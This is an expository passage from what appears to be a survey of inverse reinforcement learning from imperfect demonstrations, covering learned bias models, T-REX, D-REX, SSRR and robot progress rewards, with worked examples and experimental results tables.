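Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with a neural network instead of a hand-written model of bias. Using tasks with known rewards, they trained the network to predict the demonstrator's behaviour from a map and a reward. They then held the network fixed and, for each new task, adjusted the reward until the network's predictions matched the demonstrator's behaviour. The demonstrators were simulated people with various biases, navigating small grids. For example, one kind of hyperbolic discounter gave in to a small reward on the way to a large one, while another foresaw the temptation and took a longer, more dangerous path to avoid it.

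Shah and colleagues also tried a version without any known rewards. They assumed that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks and is close to optimal. The first assumption is not enough by itself, because someone who always pursues the opposite of their reward also satisfies it. The second assumption rules out such a person.

Learning the bias led to better inferences than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained. Even with known rewards, a slightly wrong model with exact planning did better. Chan and colleagues later found that knowing the right bias improved inference a great deal in small tasks where exact planning was possible. The poor results in 2019 therefore seem to be due more to the networks of the time than to any flaw in the idea. Even with a better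 network, telling mistakes from preferences would still require the known rewards or the assumption that people are nearly optimal.

### Models of limited planning

A second response is to assume that people make mistakes because they stop thinking too soon. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) models a person as running a known search procedure for a limited number of steps, and infers both the goal and the number of steps. Suppose someone picks the better of two prizes when the routes to both are easy to find, but picks the worse one when the route to the better prize is the same length but hard to find. The Boltzmann model cannot explain the switch, because its predictions depend on how good an option is, not on how hard it is to find.

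Such a model also gives a way to improve on the demonstrator, by running the same search for longer with the inferred goal. The predicted gain is the value of the extra planning.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents that planned between 1 and 20 steps ahead in mazes. It predicted 44 percent of their next moves, compared with 20 percent for a Boltzmann model, and it recovered the planning depths almost perfectly. These were ideal conditions, because the agents used the search procedure that the method assumed.

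With people, the advantage was much smaller. In human chess games, the method predicted 44.17 percent of moves when it fitted a separate search length to each level of player. A rival method that fitted a different setting of the same search predicted 43.77 percent, and simple imitation predicted 42.06 percent. The inferred search lengths made sense, since they rose with the players' ratings and with the time available for each move. But the researchers built the players' known goal, winning, into the model, so the experiment did not test whether the method can discover an unknown goal.

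The method would not help with the habitual commuter either. Choosing among three familiar routes takes hardly any planning, so a longer search would not correct the mistake. A learner that models every error as a lack of planning has to treat the commuter's habit as a preference for B.

### Asking people about their own mistakes

The commuter might tell us that A is the better route and that they take B out of habit. One such remark is more useful than any number of recorded trips, because it is evidence about which choices are mistakes. Christiano also preferred to build on people's considered judgement, through deliberation that they guide, rather than try to extract a hidden reward from their behaviour.

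Armstrong and Mindermann object that people's judgements of their own rationality are unstable. The order of questions can change what people say about their values, and many people fail to notice biases in themselves that they recognise in others. In a 1974 study of a well-known puzzle about risky choices, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. What a learner infers from people's self-assessments therefore depends on who questions them, and on how and when they are questioned.

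Chan and colleagues raise a similar problem for experiments that ask people to state their rewards and then check whether a learner infers the same ones. If the stated rewards are themselves biased, a learner could pass the test and still be wrong about what people want.

These objections are strongest for questions like how much someone values a career or a city's character. They are much weaker for the commuter, who can check travel times. People may also find it easier to judge particular attempts than to describe their own biases, and a ranking of recorded trips from worst to best would give the learner information that the trips do not contain.

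## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

Suppose the habitual commuter looks back on three mornings, one on each route, and ranks them from worst to best as C, B, A. A reward fits this ranking only if it gives A more than B and B more than C. Route A is best under every such reward, and taking it raises the commuter's average true reward by 3.4, whereas taking B, the best route under the reward inferred with the Boltzmann model, lowers it by 0.6. The difference comes entirely from the commuter's judgement of which mornings went well.

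T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation) applies the same idea to runs that last thousands of steps. Brown and colleagues used it in the 2019 Atari experiments described earlier.

### From a ranking to a reward

The input is a list of recorded runs, ordered from worst to best. The learner needs only what happened at each step, such as the images on the screen, and not scores or the demonstrator's actions. It searches for a reward that gives each run a higher total than any run ranked below it.

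A neural network computes the reward of each image. To train it, the learner repeatedly takes two runs, i and j, with j ranked higher. It adds up the network's rewards over each run to get the totals R̂(i) and R̂(j), and computes

P(j is better) = exp(R̂(j)) / [exp(R̂(i)) + exp(R̂(j))]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. The loss for the pair is −ln P(j is better), and training adjusts the network to minimise the losses. If the two totals are equal, P is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the better run is ahead by 1, the loss falls to 0.31, and if it is ahead by 5, the loss is less than 0.01. A reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstrator optimal, but it also makes the two totals equal for every pair, so the loss stays at 0.69.

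The Bradley–Terry model is the Boltzmann model applied to a choice between two runs, with beta set to 1. T-REX therefore still assumes random mistakes, but by the ranker instead of the demonstrator. The demonstrator can play badly for any reason, as long as someone can tell the bad runs from the better ones. The problem of scale remains, because once the network orders every pair correctly, doubling all the rewards reduces the loss further. The size of a predicted gain therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

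Twelve runs give only 66 pairs, which is very little data for a network that has to interpret images. T-REX therefore cuts the runs into short clips and labels a clip from a higher-ranked run as better than a clip of the same length from a lower-ranked one. This produces many more labeled pairs, although some labels are wrong because good runs contain bad moments. For most of the Atari games, Brown and colleagues used 6,000 pairs of clips, each 50 to 100 observations long. They also hid the score and the number of lives left so that the network could not use them to infer the ranking.

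Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the finished reward. The ranker has no further part in it.

### Why the predicted gain can be positive

The zero-gain proof relies on the optimality assumption, which T-REX does not make. The ranking orders the recorded runs by reward but does not limit how much reward an unrecorded behaviour can earn.

In a task without randomness, a strict ranking guarantees a positive predicted gain over the demonstrator's average, because a policy can repeat the best run, whose predicted total is higher than the average. Beating the best run is harder to predict, because the learner has to extrapolate the reward to behaviour better than any in the data.

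When the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison gives a linear inequality on the weights. Suppose the features are punctuality and comfort, with weights w₁ and w₂, and someone ranks a run with feature counts (3, 5) above one with counts (4, 2). Then 3w₁ + 5w₂ > 4w₁ + 2w₂, so 3w₂ > w₁. This inequality cuts the space of possible weights in two and removes one side, called a half-space, as a comparison with a rival policy does under the optimality assumption.

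If the ranker also puts a run with counts of (5, 4) above one with (2, 5), then 3w₁ > w₂. Both conditions can hold only if both weights are positive, so two comparisons are enough to establish their signs, which Syed and Schapire's method needs the designer to supply. About 15 percent of the possible directions for the weights satisfy both conditions.

In their paper on automatically ranked demonstrations, Brown and colleagues estimate how quickly this process narrows the possibilities. They calculate that k random comparisons leave about 1 in 2ᵏ of the wrong rewards, so seven comparisons would remove 99 percent of them. The calculation relies on several idealised premises:

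- The true reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already has.
- The ranker makes no mistakes.
- The comparisons are a random sample of all possible pairs of runs, including runs far better than any demonstration.
- Each comparison removes half of the wrong rewards that are still left, as if no wrong reward were harder to rule out than any other.

The last premise fails for rewards that are nearly right, because few comparisons can rule them out. The third premise is also unrealistic, and Brown and colleagues call such sampling infeasible in practice. Comparisons from a single ranking also overlap heavily. With twelve ranked runs, the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 55, so the 66 pairs do not halve the set of possible rewards 66 times.

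So the formula is best read as explaining why a few comparisons can be very informative. It does not show that a dozen weak runs are enough to identify the best policy.

### Results in games and simulated robots

The Atari demonstrations came from partly trained programs, with twelve recordings per game. Brown and colleagues first ranked the recordings by their true scores. They then repeated the experiment with rankings from paid online workers, who watched pairs of recordings and chose the better one.

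| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | Workers' accuracy | T-REX, workers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 63% | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 88% | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 59% | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 78% | 3 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 80% | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 76% | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 80% | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 85% | 1,005 |

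With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. A cloned policy scored below the demonstrations' average in all eight. Each T-REX score is the best of three training runs, so a typical run would score lower.

Space Invaders provides some of the clearest evidence that a reward can extrapolate correctly. In the recordings Brown and colleagues used to check the reward, the moment with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstration had cleared the screen.

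In Pong, the learned reward was less sound because it favoured long, close games rather than wins. This probably worked as a guide to the demonstrations, all of which were losses, because a game lost 21–15 takes more rallies than one lost 21–0. The policy trained on this reward beat the best demonstration but still lost by two points on average, in a game that a perfect player wins by 21. The Q\*bert policy had found a trick that the reward did not account for. For both reasons, the count of seven games overstates how often the reward itself was right.

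Brown and colleagues also used recordings of human beginners, ranked by score. T-REX beat the best human recording in three of five games:

| Game | Best human recording | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 4,210 | 20,000 |
| Q\*bert | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 470 | 1,092 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,360 | 551 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,600 | 0 |

The last two games and Hero all require the player to navigate a maze while pursuing several objectives. A ranking of whole runs shows little about when each objective matters.

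In three simulated walking tasks, the true reward was mainly the distance covered. The first two rows of the next table use the weakest demonstrations, and the third uses better ones:

| Robot | Best demonstration | T-REX | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Ant | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

The Hopper policy came close to the performance achievable with the true reward. The HalfCheetah demonstrations showed a robot crawling, and the T-REX policy crawled faster but did not run. For Ant, the predicted returns followed the true ones less closely, and the policy covered less than a seventh of the best demonstration's distance.

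Weak demonstrations leave more room for improvement, so methods are hard to compare when their demonstrations differ in quality. Brown and colleagues compare T-REX with a 2018 system that used 3,400 comparisons, collected while its policy was training, and beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games. But that system started from demonstrations that scored 38 times higher on average than T-REX's.

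### Wrong rankings and rankings by date

Brown and colleagues tested how many ranking errors T-REX can tolerate by swapping neighbouring runs in the Hopper ranking until a chosen share of all pairs was in the wrong order. Performance held up fairly well until about 15 percent of pairs were wrong. Swapping neighbours mostly misorders runs of similar quality, as a careful but fallible ranker might.

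The online workers made more errors than that in most games, yet T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight. The share of pairs they ranked correctly was a poor predictor of how well the policy did. Compared with training on the true ranking, the policy did slightly better on Beam Rider, where workers were right about only 63 percent of pairs, and much worse on Pong, where they were right about 80 percent. Some of this may be chance, since each game had three training runs, but it also matters which pairs people get wrong. For example, if most workers mistake frantic play for good play, a majority vote does not correct the error, and the network learns it.

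For the walking robots, Brown and colleagues also ranked the runs by when the demonstrator produced them, assuming that later runs were better. The HalfCheetah policy covered 51.4 with this ranking, compared with 46.9 with the true one, and the Hopper policy covered 10.7, compared with 15.1. This method needs no ranker, but the order of the runs still carried indirect information about the true reward, because the demonstrator was a program that was improving by training on that reward. The order of a person's practice attempts would carry similar information only if practice was helping.

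### When a correct ranking leads to the wrong answer

Suppose a delivery robot has a top speed of 10, and its true reward at speed v is v(10 − v). Going faster saves time, but above a certain speed the robot starts to spill its load. The demonstrations show it moving at speeds of 1, 2 and 3, and the ranker correctly puts them in that order. The learner fits a reward of w × v, with w = 1:

| Speed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
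|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 9 | 16 | 21 | 25 | 16 | 0 |
| Inferred reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

The inferred reward orders all three demonstrations correctly, so more comparisons among them would not expose any error. Optimising this reward leads to a speed of 10, where the predicted gain over the best demonstration is 7 but the true gain is −21. The best speed under the true reward is 5, only a little beyond the data.

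A more flexible reward doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the learner fits av + bv², a form that includes the true reward. The ranking then shows only that the best speed is above 2.5. Every speed from there to 10 is best under some reward that fits the ranking.

Adding a demonstration that is too fast would guarantee that the learner beats the demonstrations' average reward. If the robot also makes a run at speed 8, and the ranker correctly places it below the run at speed 3, the best speed under any reward that fits the ranking must lie between 2.5 and 5.5. The true reward in that range is at least 18.75, which is higher than the four demonstrations' average of 15.5, though not always higher than the best one's 21.

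People can often recognise a performance they could not give themselves, and T-REX works because their judgement provides this extra information. But they can judge only the runs they see. A ranker who knows that a speed of 10 would be a disaster cannot express this by ranking three slow runs. Outside the range of the data, the learned reward is reliable only if the features that separated good runs from bad ones still do so. In Breakout, destroying more bricks is good until none are left, but in Pong, prolonging the game stops being useful once the player could be winning.

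### What the designer adds

The designer supplies some of the assumptions that guide extrapolation. For example, when T-REX compares two Atari runs, the clip from the better run never starts earlier than the clip from the worse one. Brown and colleagues found that this constraint worked better than choosing clips freely. It encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses, which helps when the goal is to get further.

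They also passed the network's output through a function that keeps every reward between 0 and 1. This keeps training stable, but it also means that every additional step earns a positive reward, which favours longer games. That bias may have contributed to the trouble in Pong, although Brown and colleagues attribute the trouble to overfitting to the weak demonstrations.

For the walking robots, the final reward was the learned reward plus a standard penalty for effort. A policy trained on the penalty alone didn't move forward, so the ranking was still necessary. But the final reward also relied on the designer's knowledge of robots, not just the ranker's knowledge of good runs.

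### Training on recorded data alone

T-REX normally trains its policy by trial and error in a simulator. Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of reward in *TROFI*, where the learner has only a fixed set of recordings, as a game studio might have from its players. They took 12 datasets from simulated walking robots, ranked some of the runs by their true returns, and labelled all the data with the inferred reward. On the scale below, 100 is roughly expert performance.

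| How the policy was trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cloning the recorded actions | 48.6 |
| True reward | 82.7 |
| Inferred reward, best share of runs ranked for each dataset | 84.8 |
| Inferred reward, 5% of runs ranked | 80.3 |
| The same reward for every step | 36.3 |
| Random rewards | 25.0 |

Ranking 5 percent of the runs, which was only ten runs in one dataset, worked almost as well as knowing the true reward. In another dataset, Sestini and colleagues moved 20 percent of the ranked runs to the wrong positions, and the score fell only from 92.5 to 90.0.

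The inferred reward's small lead over the true one does not mean it was more accurate. The lead disappears when the same share of runs is ranked in every dataset. Sestini and colleagues also found that some rewards make long-term value easier for the training algorithm to estimate. Rescaling the true reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged, improved the result in the one dataset where they tried it.

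On a dataset of mediocre Hopper runs, a policy trained on random rewards scored 49.0 and a cloned policy scored 30.0. Beating a cloned policy is therefore not enough to show that a reward contains useful information. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 80.3 on the same data, and its lead over the random-reward policy is much stronger evidence that the inferred reward is informative.

On 12 datasets from a simulated robot hand, training with the inferred reward gave an average score of 10.7, compared with 58.9 for cloning. Training with the true reward did no better, at 10.3, so the inferred reward cannot be the main reason for the failure. A different training algorithm raised the inferred-reward average to 49.0, still below cloning.

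*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) retested T-REX with demonstrations of varying quality. In a simple pole-balancing task, T-REX continued to beat the best demonstration as quality fell, and it did exceptionally well on HalfCheetah. In the other tasks, the paper's own method tended to cope better with poor demonstrations. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) identifies another weakness. T-REX fixes its reward before training the policy, so nothing corrects the reward if the policy reaches situations that none of the demonstrations contained.

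### Robot rewards from the order of video frames

Recent work in robotics often uses rankings that are easier to obtain. In a video of a robot completing a task, later frames usually show more progress than earlier ones, so the frames can be ranked by time. Zhang, Wu and colleagues survey these methods in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) and note that the methods assume progress is steady over time. Real progress is uneven, since a robot may spend a long time lining up a part and then insert it in a moment.

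Frame order also provides less information than a ranking of whole runs. The last frame gets the highest reward even if the demonstrator finished the task poorly, and fumbling halfway through still counts as progress. A robot may learn to reach the same end state sooner, but it can't learn from frame order that a different end state would have been better.

*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to predict from a video how much of the task was complete. The target for frame t of a video with T frames was t/T. A network trained only on successful videos might learn to treat any passage of time as progress, so the training also included videos that stop partway and then run backwards. In these, a robot that was picking up a cup appears to drop it, and the target falls.

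The network scored 0.82 at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts at new tasks, where 1 means perfect agreement with the true order. Without the rewound videos, it scored only 0.56. Giving the network the position of every frame improved its predictions for successful videos but lowered its ranking score to 0.71, probably because it then based its predictions partly on elapsed time.

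On a real two-armed robot, an hour of practice with this reward raised the average success rate across five tasks from 12 to 68 percent, while a rival reward raised it only from 8 to 10 percent. The robot also received a bonus when a human supervisor judged that it had succeeded, so part of the true reward was available. In simulation, training with the bonus alone achieved almost nothing, while training with both the bonus and the learned reward reached 79 percent on unseen tasks.

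*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) combined frame order with comparisons between whole videos. Its data contained more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many failed attempts. A program generated the comparisons by pairing successes with failures, videos of the right task with videos of the wrong one, and normal videos with rewound ones. Every video in a comparison had eight frames, so that the model could not learn to judge quality by length.

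They then tested three versions of the model on videos from settings it had never seen:

| Training signal | Correlation with time in successful videos | Agreement with the true ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Frame order only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Frame order and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

All three versions tracked progress in successful videos almost equally well, but they differed greatly in how well they told good attempts from bad ones. As with the robot at speed 8, examples of worse behaviour provided information that the successful runs lacked.

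In tests on a real robot arm, practice with Robometer's reward raised the success rate from 20 to 85 percent on a simple task and from 20 to 70 percent on a two-stage task. Practice with an earlier reward model, RoboReward, resulted in rates of 55 and 20 percent. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

These gains are over the robot's own starting policy. Zhang, Luo and colleagues assume that the people who recorded their demonstrations succeeded every time, so a robot that succeeds 68 percent of the time has not beaten them. The experiments show that a reward learned from ordered data can guide practice on a real robot, but unlike the Atari results, they are not evidence that the learner can outperform its demonstrator.

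Newer models have improved on Robometer. *Event2Reward* (2026) used five successful and five flawed attempts per task, with about a minute of human annotation. After half an hour of practice, robots using its reward succeeded on 60.0 percent of precise insertion attempts, compared with 37.8 percent for Robometer given the same recordings. On other handling tasks, the success rates were 90.0 and 81.7 percent.

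*TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports that pairwise judgements, whether from people or reward models, often contradict the order implied by numerical scores, and that training on both then gives the model conflicting signals. Some sets of judgements cannot fit any reward, such as when people prefer the first attempt to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

A higher success rate does not settle whether a reward is right, even when the comparisons are consistent. Zhang, Wu and colleagues point out that the success rate also depends on how the robot explores, how its policy works and how people reset the scene between attempts.

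## Making rankings by adding noise to a copied policy

T-REX gets its extra information from whoever ranks the runs. In their paper on automatically ranked demonstrations, Brown and colleagues tried to do without that person. They reasoned that a policy gets worse if it sometimes acts at random. A learner could therefore copy the demonstrator, spoil the copy by known amounts, and rank the results by how little it had spoiled them. They called this method D-REX, for disturbance-based reward extrapolation. It has five steps:

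1. Train a cloned policy on the demonstrations, which need no ranking.
2. Choose several noise levels between 0 and 1. At noise level ε, the policy takes a random action with probability ε at each step and otherwise does what the cloned policy would do.
3. Record a batch of runs at each level.
4. Label every run as better than every run with more noise, and fit a reward to these labels with T-REX's ranking loss.
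5. Train a new policy on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

For Atari games, Brown and colleagues turned ten demonstrations per game into 100 ranked runs, 20 at each of five noise levels from 2 to 100 percent, and cut the runs into 40,000 labelled pairs of clips. For simulated robots, they used 20 noise levels and discarded pairs whose levels differed by less than 30 percentage points, which made training more stable.

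### When more noise means worse play

D-REX relies on two assumptions. The cloned policy must do better than random play, and adding more noise to it must lower its return.

A simplified proof in the paper supports the second assumption by counting mistakes. Suppose there are n actions, exactly one of them is right in each state, and the cloned policy picks it with probability q, which is the same everywhere. At noise level ε, the share of wrong actions is

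(1 − q)(1 − ε) + ε(n − 1)/n

The first term covers the steps where the cloned policy chooses the wrong action, and the second covers the steps where the random choice is wrong. With many actions, the total is close to 1 − q(1 − ε), which rises from 1 − q without noise to 1 when every action is random. If q is 0.6 and a run lasts 1,000 steps, the policy makes about 400 mistakes without noise and about 550 at a noise level of 0.25. The count typically varies by only about 16 between runs at the same noise level, so the noisier run will almost always contain more mistakes. With few actions, mistakes increase with noise only if q is greater than 1/n, meaning that the cloned policy is right more often than a random choice would be.

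The proof treats the steps as independent, although in most tasks one bad move leads to a worse position. Brown and colleagues add a bound to address this. If each step can lose at most 1, the loss over T steps, compared with an optimal policy, is at most T² × [1 − q(1 − ε)]. This bound increases with the noise, but that does not prove that the actual loss increases too.

The experiments are more convincing. In two simulated walking tasks and seven Atari games, the average return of the cloned policies fell almost steadily as the noise increased, until it matched that of random play.

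### The three routes under added noise

The commuter takes route B every morning, and the true rewards are 10 for route A, 6 for B and 0 for C. The cloned policy also always takes B.

| Noise level | Route A | Route B | Route C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.00 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 67% | 17% | 5.67 |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 5.33 |

Both assumptions hold here, even though the proof's condition fails. The cloned policy is wrong every morning, so noise reduces the share of mistakes from 100 to 67 percent. The average reward still falls because a trip on C is a much worse mistake than a trip on B.

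So the ranking is correct, but it doesn't help. On average, a reward fits the ranking if

r(B) > [r(A) + r(C)] / 2

The true rewards satisfy this condition, since 6 is greater than 5. Rewards of 0, 6 and 10 also satisfy it, and they make C the best route. Every pair of noise levels leads to the same inequality, so adding levels or runs doesn't rule out any more rewards. Because A and C are equally common at every level, fitting the ranking loss gives them the same value and puts B above both. The predicted gain is therefore zero, although switching to A would actually gain 4.

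The assumptions can also fail with no sign in the data. If C were worth 3 instead of 0, random choice would earn 6.33, and adding noise would improve results. The learner would then rank the noise levels in reverse order, but the commuter's trips would look the same as before.

The noisy and habitual commuters take all three routes, so a cloned policy that reproduces their percentages gives D-REX more to work with. Suppose the learner compares trips by this policy with completely random ones. Take all the pairs with one trip on A and one on B. The cloned policy made the trip on A in a share P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)] of them, where P is its frequency for each route. The ranking loss is therefore lowest when

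r(A) − r(B) = ln P(A) − ln P(B)

and the same is true of the other pairs of routes. This is exactly the reward that the Boltzmann model gives with beta set to 1. Any other two noise levels put the routes in the same order. The new policy therefore gains 2.2 over the noisy commuter and loses 0.6 with the habitual one, as it did under the Boltzmann model. Random noise contains no information about what a commuter wants, so when each route has its own separate reward, D-REX can only use the percentages that were already in the data.

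### Features that different situations share

The method has better prospects when the same feature matters in many situations. Suppose the designer describes each route only by its travel time, which is 20 minutes for A, 30 for B and 45 for C. The commuter always takes B, while random choice averages 31.7 minutes. Since noise makes trips longer on average, the learner infers that shorter trips are better and chooses A, for a true gain of 4.

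Suppose C takes only 35 minutes but is still worth 0, perhaps because it crosses a dangerous junction. Random choice then averages 28.3 minutes. Noise now shortens the average trip, so the learner infers that longer trips are better, chooses C and loses 6. Both of D-REX's assumptions still hold, but the learner fails because its feature, travel time, no longer explains why random trips are worse.

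Brown and colleagues describe the principle in similar terms. Features that become more common with noise are probably bad, features that become rarer are probably good, and features that stay the same can probably be ignored. In effect, D-REX estimates the sign of each feature's weight in the reward. If noise makes a robot stumble and cover less ground, for example, the learner can infer that distance is good and look for ways to go further than the demonstrator did. The extra information comes partly from the simulator, which shows what incompetent behaviour looks like in that task, and partly from the assumption that the demonstrator was trying to avoid such behaviour.

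### Results in games and simulated robots

Partly trained programs supplied all the demonstrations, so these experiments did not test human habits. The table compares D-REX with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a policy until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour apart from the demonstrator's. The last column shows a control in which the program received a reward of 1 for every time step, whatever it did.

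| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | GAIL | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 2,700 | Not tested |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | 85 | Not tested |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 738 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 554 | 1 |
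| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where the demonstrator won by 3.7 points on average and the new policy lost by 9.5. In Q\*bert, the policy exploited a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. As in the T-REX experiments, each D-REX score is the best of three training runs.

The Hopper result is weak evidence for ranking by noise, because GAIL, which only tries to match the demonstrator, did even better. Chen and colleagues suggest that gains on Hopper might come easily because, in the standard version of the task, the episode ends when the robot falls. Its total reward is therefore almost proportional to how long it stays up, and any constant positive reward would correlate almost perfectly with the true one.

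The control, a constant reward, shows how much of the improvement in the games could come from survival alone. Like T-REX, D-REX gives some reward for every extra step. The constant reward beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, and in Beam Rider it produced about two thirds of D-REX's advantage. In Space Invaders, however, the control fell short of the best demonstration and D-REX exceeded it, so the inferred reward must have contained something more useful than a survival bonus.

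D-REX's advantage was also large in Enduro and Seaquest, but these results are harder to interpret. A player can prolong both games indefinitely by doing nothing, which explains why the control failed. Brown and colleagues helped D-REX avoid this by adding four clips of a player doing nothing for each game and ranking them below everything else. Without these clips, some of the trained programs stayed at the start screen collecting small rewards.

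Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the clips add some knowledge of the task, and that doing nothing might be the best policy in a very dangerous situation. They did not report a control that gave a reward of 1 for every step except idle ones, which would have shown how much of the advantage in Enduro and Seaquest came from the clips. Their claim that D-REX needs no supervision beyond the demonstrations is slightly too strong for the Atari results because, although they used no human ranking, they trained the learner to treat inaction as the worst option.

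### Performance does not fall in even steps

A ranking shows which noise level is better but not by how much. Suppose a task needs ten correct moves in a row and any random action ruins the attempt. A perfect policy succeeds every time without noise, 35 percent of the time at a noise level of 0.1, and 0.1 percent of the time at 0.5. Raising the noise from 0 to 0.1 therefore lowers the success rate far more than any increase beyond 0.5.

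Chen and colleagues argued in 2020 that D-REX does not account for this. They proved that if three runs have different noise levels and the totals of the best and worst are fixed, the ranking loss is lowest when the middle run's total is halfway between them. Noise levels of 0, 1 and 100 percent would therefore lead to the same totals as levels of 0, 50 and 100 percent.

The theorem is a weaker objection than it seems, because it assumes the learner can set each run's total reward freely. In practice, a network computes the total from what happens in the run. A run with 1 percent noise usually looks much like one with none, so the network could hardly give it a total halfway between those of a noiseless run and random play.

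To measure how noise actually affects performance, Chen and colleagues trained policies on the true reward in five Atari games and five robot tasks, then added noise. Performance closely followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that here starts flat, falls steeply, then levels off. The average R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, was 0.996 for the sigmoid and 0.812 under D-REX's assumption. The Atari results are weak support because they fit a curve with four adjustable parameters to only five noise levels. The robot tasks had 20 levels, so a good fit there is more informative.

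Their own method, SSRR (self-supervised reward regression), uses this curve:

1. Fit a first reward and a policy to the demonstrations with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains the reward to distinguish the demonstrations from the policy's own runs.
2. Add noise to the policy, score the noisy runs with the first reward, and fit a sigmoid to the scores.
3. Fit a second reward so that each run's total matches the height of the sigmoid at its noise level.
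4. Train a new policy on the second reward.

Noisy-AIRL adds noise during the first step so that the first reward is trained on some bad behaviour before it is used to score any.

The weakness of this procedure is that the first reward comes from the same demonstrations. That reward can be used to estimate how quickly noise makes behaviour unlike the demonstrator's, but it provides no independent evidence of how good the demonstrator was or what better behaviour would look like. For the commuter who always takes B, the first reward would rank B highest, noise would add trips on A and C equally, and the second reward would favour B again. The sigmoid improves the spacing between degrees of bad performance, but any gain over the demonstrator still depends on shared features.

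Chen and colleagues tested both methods on three simulated robots. They changed Hopper and Ant so that episodes no longer ended when the robot fell, which removed the shortcut of rewarding survival. This table shows how well the inferred rewards correlated with the true one, depending on which policy produced the noisy runs:

| Task | D-REX, cloned policy | SSRR, cloned policy | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL policy | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL policy |
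|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.845 | 0.883 | 0.860 | 0.941 |
| Hopper | −0.023 | −0.050 | 0.880 | 0.940 |
| Ant | 0.621 | 0.649 | 0.199 | 0.970 |

The first column of results shows D-REX as Brown and colleagues designed it, and the last shows the complete version of SSRR. The SSRR paper's introduction gives D-REX a higher figure on Hopper, 0.797, but the paper's results show that this figure came from runs by an ordinary AIRL policy rather than a cloned one.

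With runs from a cloned policy, replacing D-REX's ranking with SSRR's sigmoid made little difference. On Hopper, both methods failed with those runs and worked with runs from Noisy-AIRL, so the source of the runs mattered much more than the choice between a ranking and a sigmoid. On Ant, Noisy-AIRL made D-REX worse and SSRR much better.

The policies trained on these rewards scored as follows:

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
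|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,157 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

D-REX scored 49, 39 and 89 percent higher than the average demonstration on the three tasks, and SSRR scored 163, 192 and 241 percent higher. But for each method and task, Chen and colleagues fitted five rewards and trained a policy on the one that correlated best with the true reward. A learner that does not know the true reward cannot make this choice. The selection may also explain how D-REX beat the Hopper demonstrations even though the average correlation between its fitted rewards and the true reward was about zero on that task.

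The researchers also taught a real robot arm to play a topspin stroke in table tennis. They guided the arm by hand through five weak strokes, and SSRR learned from these. Its successful returns were 32 percent faster than the demonstrated ones, and the ball's downward acceleration was 14 percent greater, which suggests more spin. The policy succeeded on 75 percent of its strokes, compared with 20 percent for AIRL. The comparison of speed and spin leaves out failed strokes, so it shows that the robot could hit a better shot than those demonstrated, but not that it played better overall.

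### Weakening the copy in other ways

Random actions are a crude way to produce bad behaviour. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021) points out that noise has little effect while a robot is standing idle but can ruin a difficult manoeuvre. Random actions may also not produce bad enough behaviour. If the goal is to run forwards, a robot that runs backwards does worse than one that acts at random and stays roughly where it is.

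Their method, S3RR, keeps SSRR's curve but trains several imitators of different quality instead of adding noise to one. To make some imitators weaker, they tried fewer demonstrations, smaller networks, and a penalty that pushes more of a network's weights towards zero.

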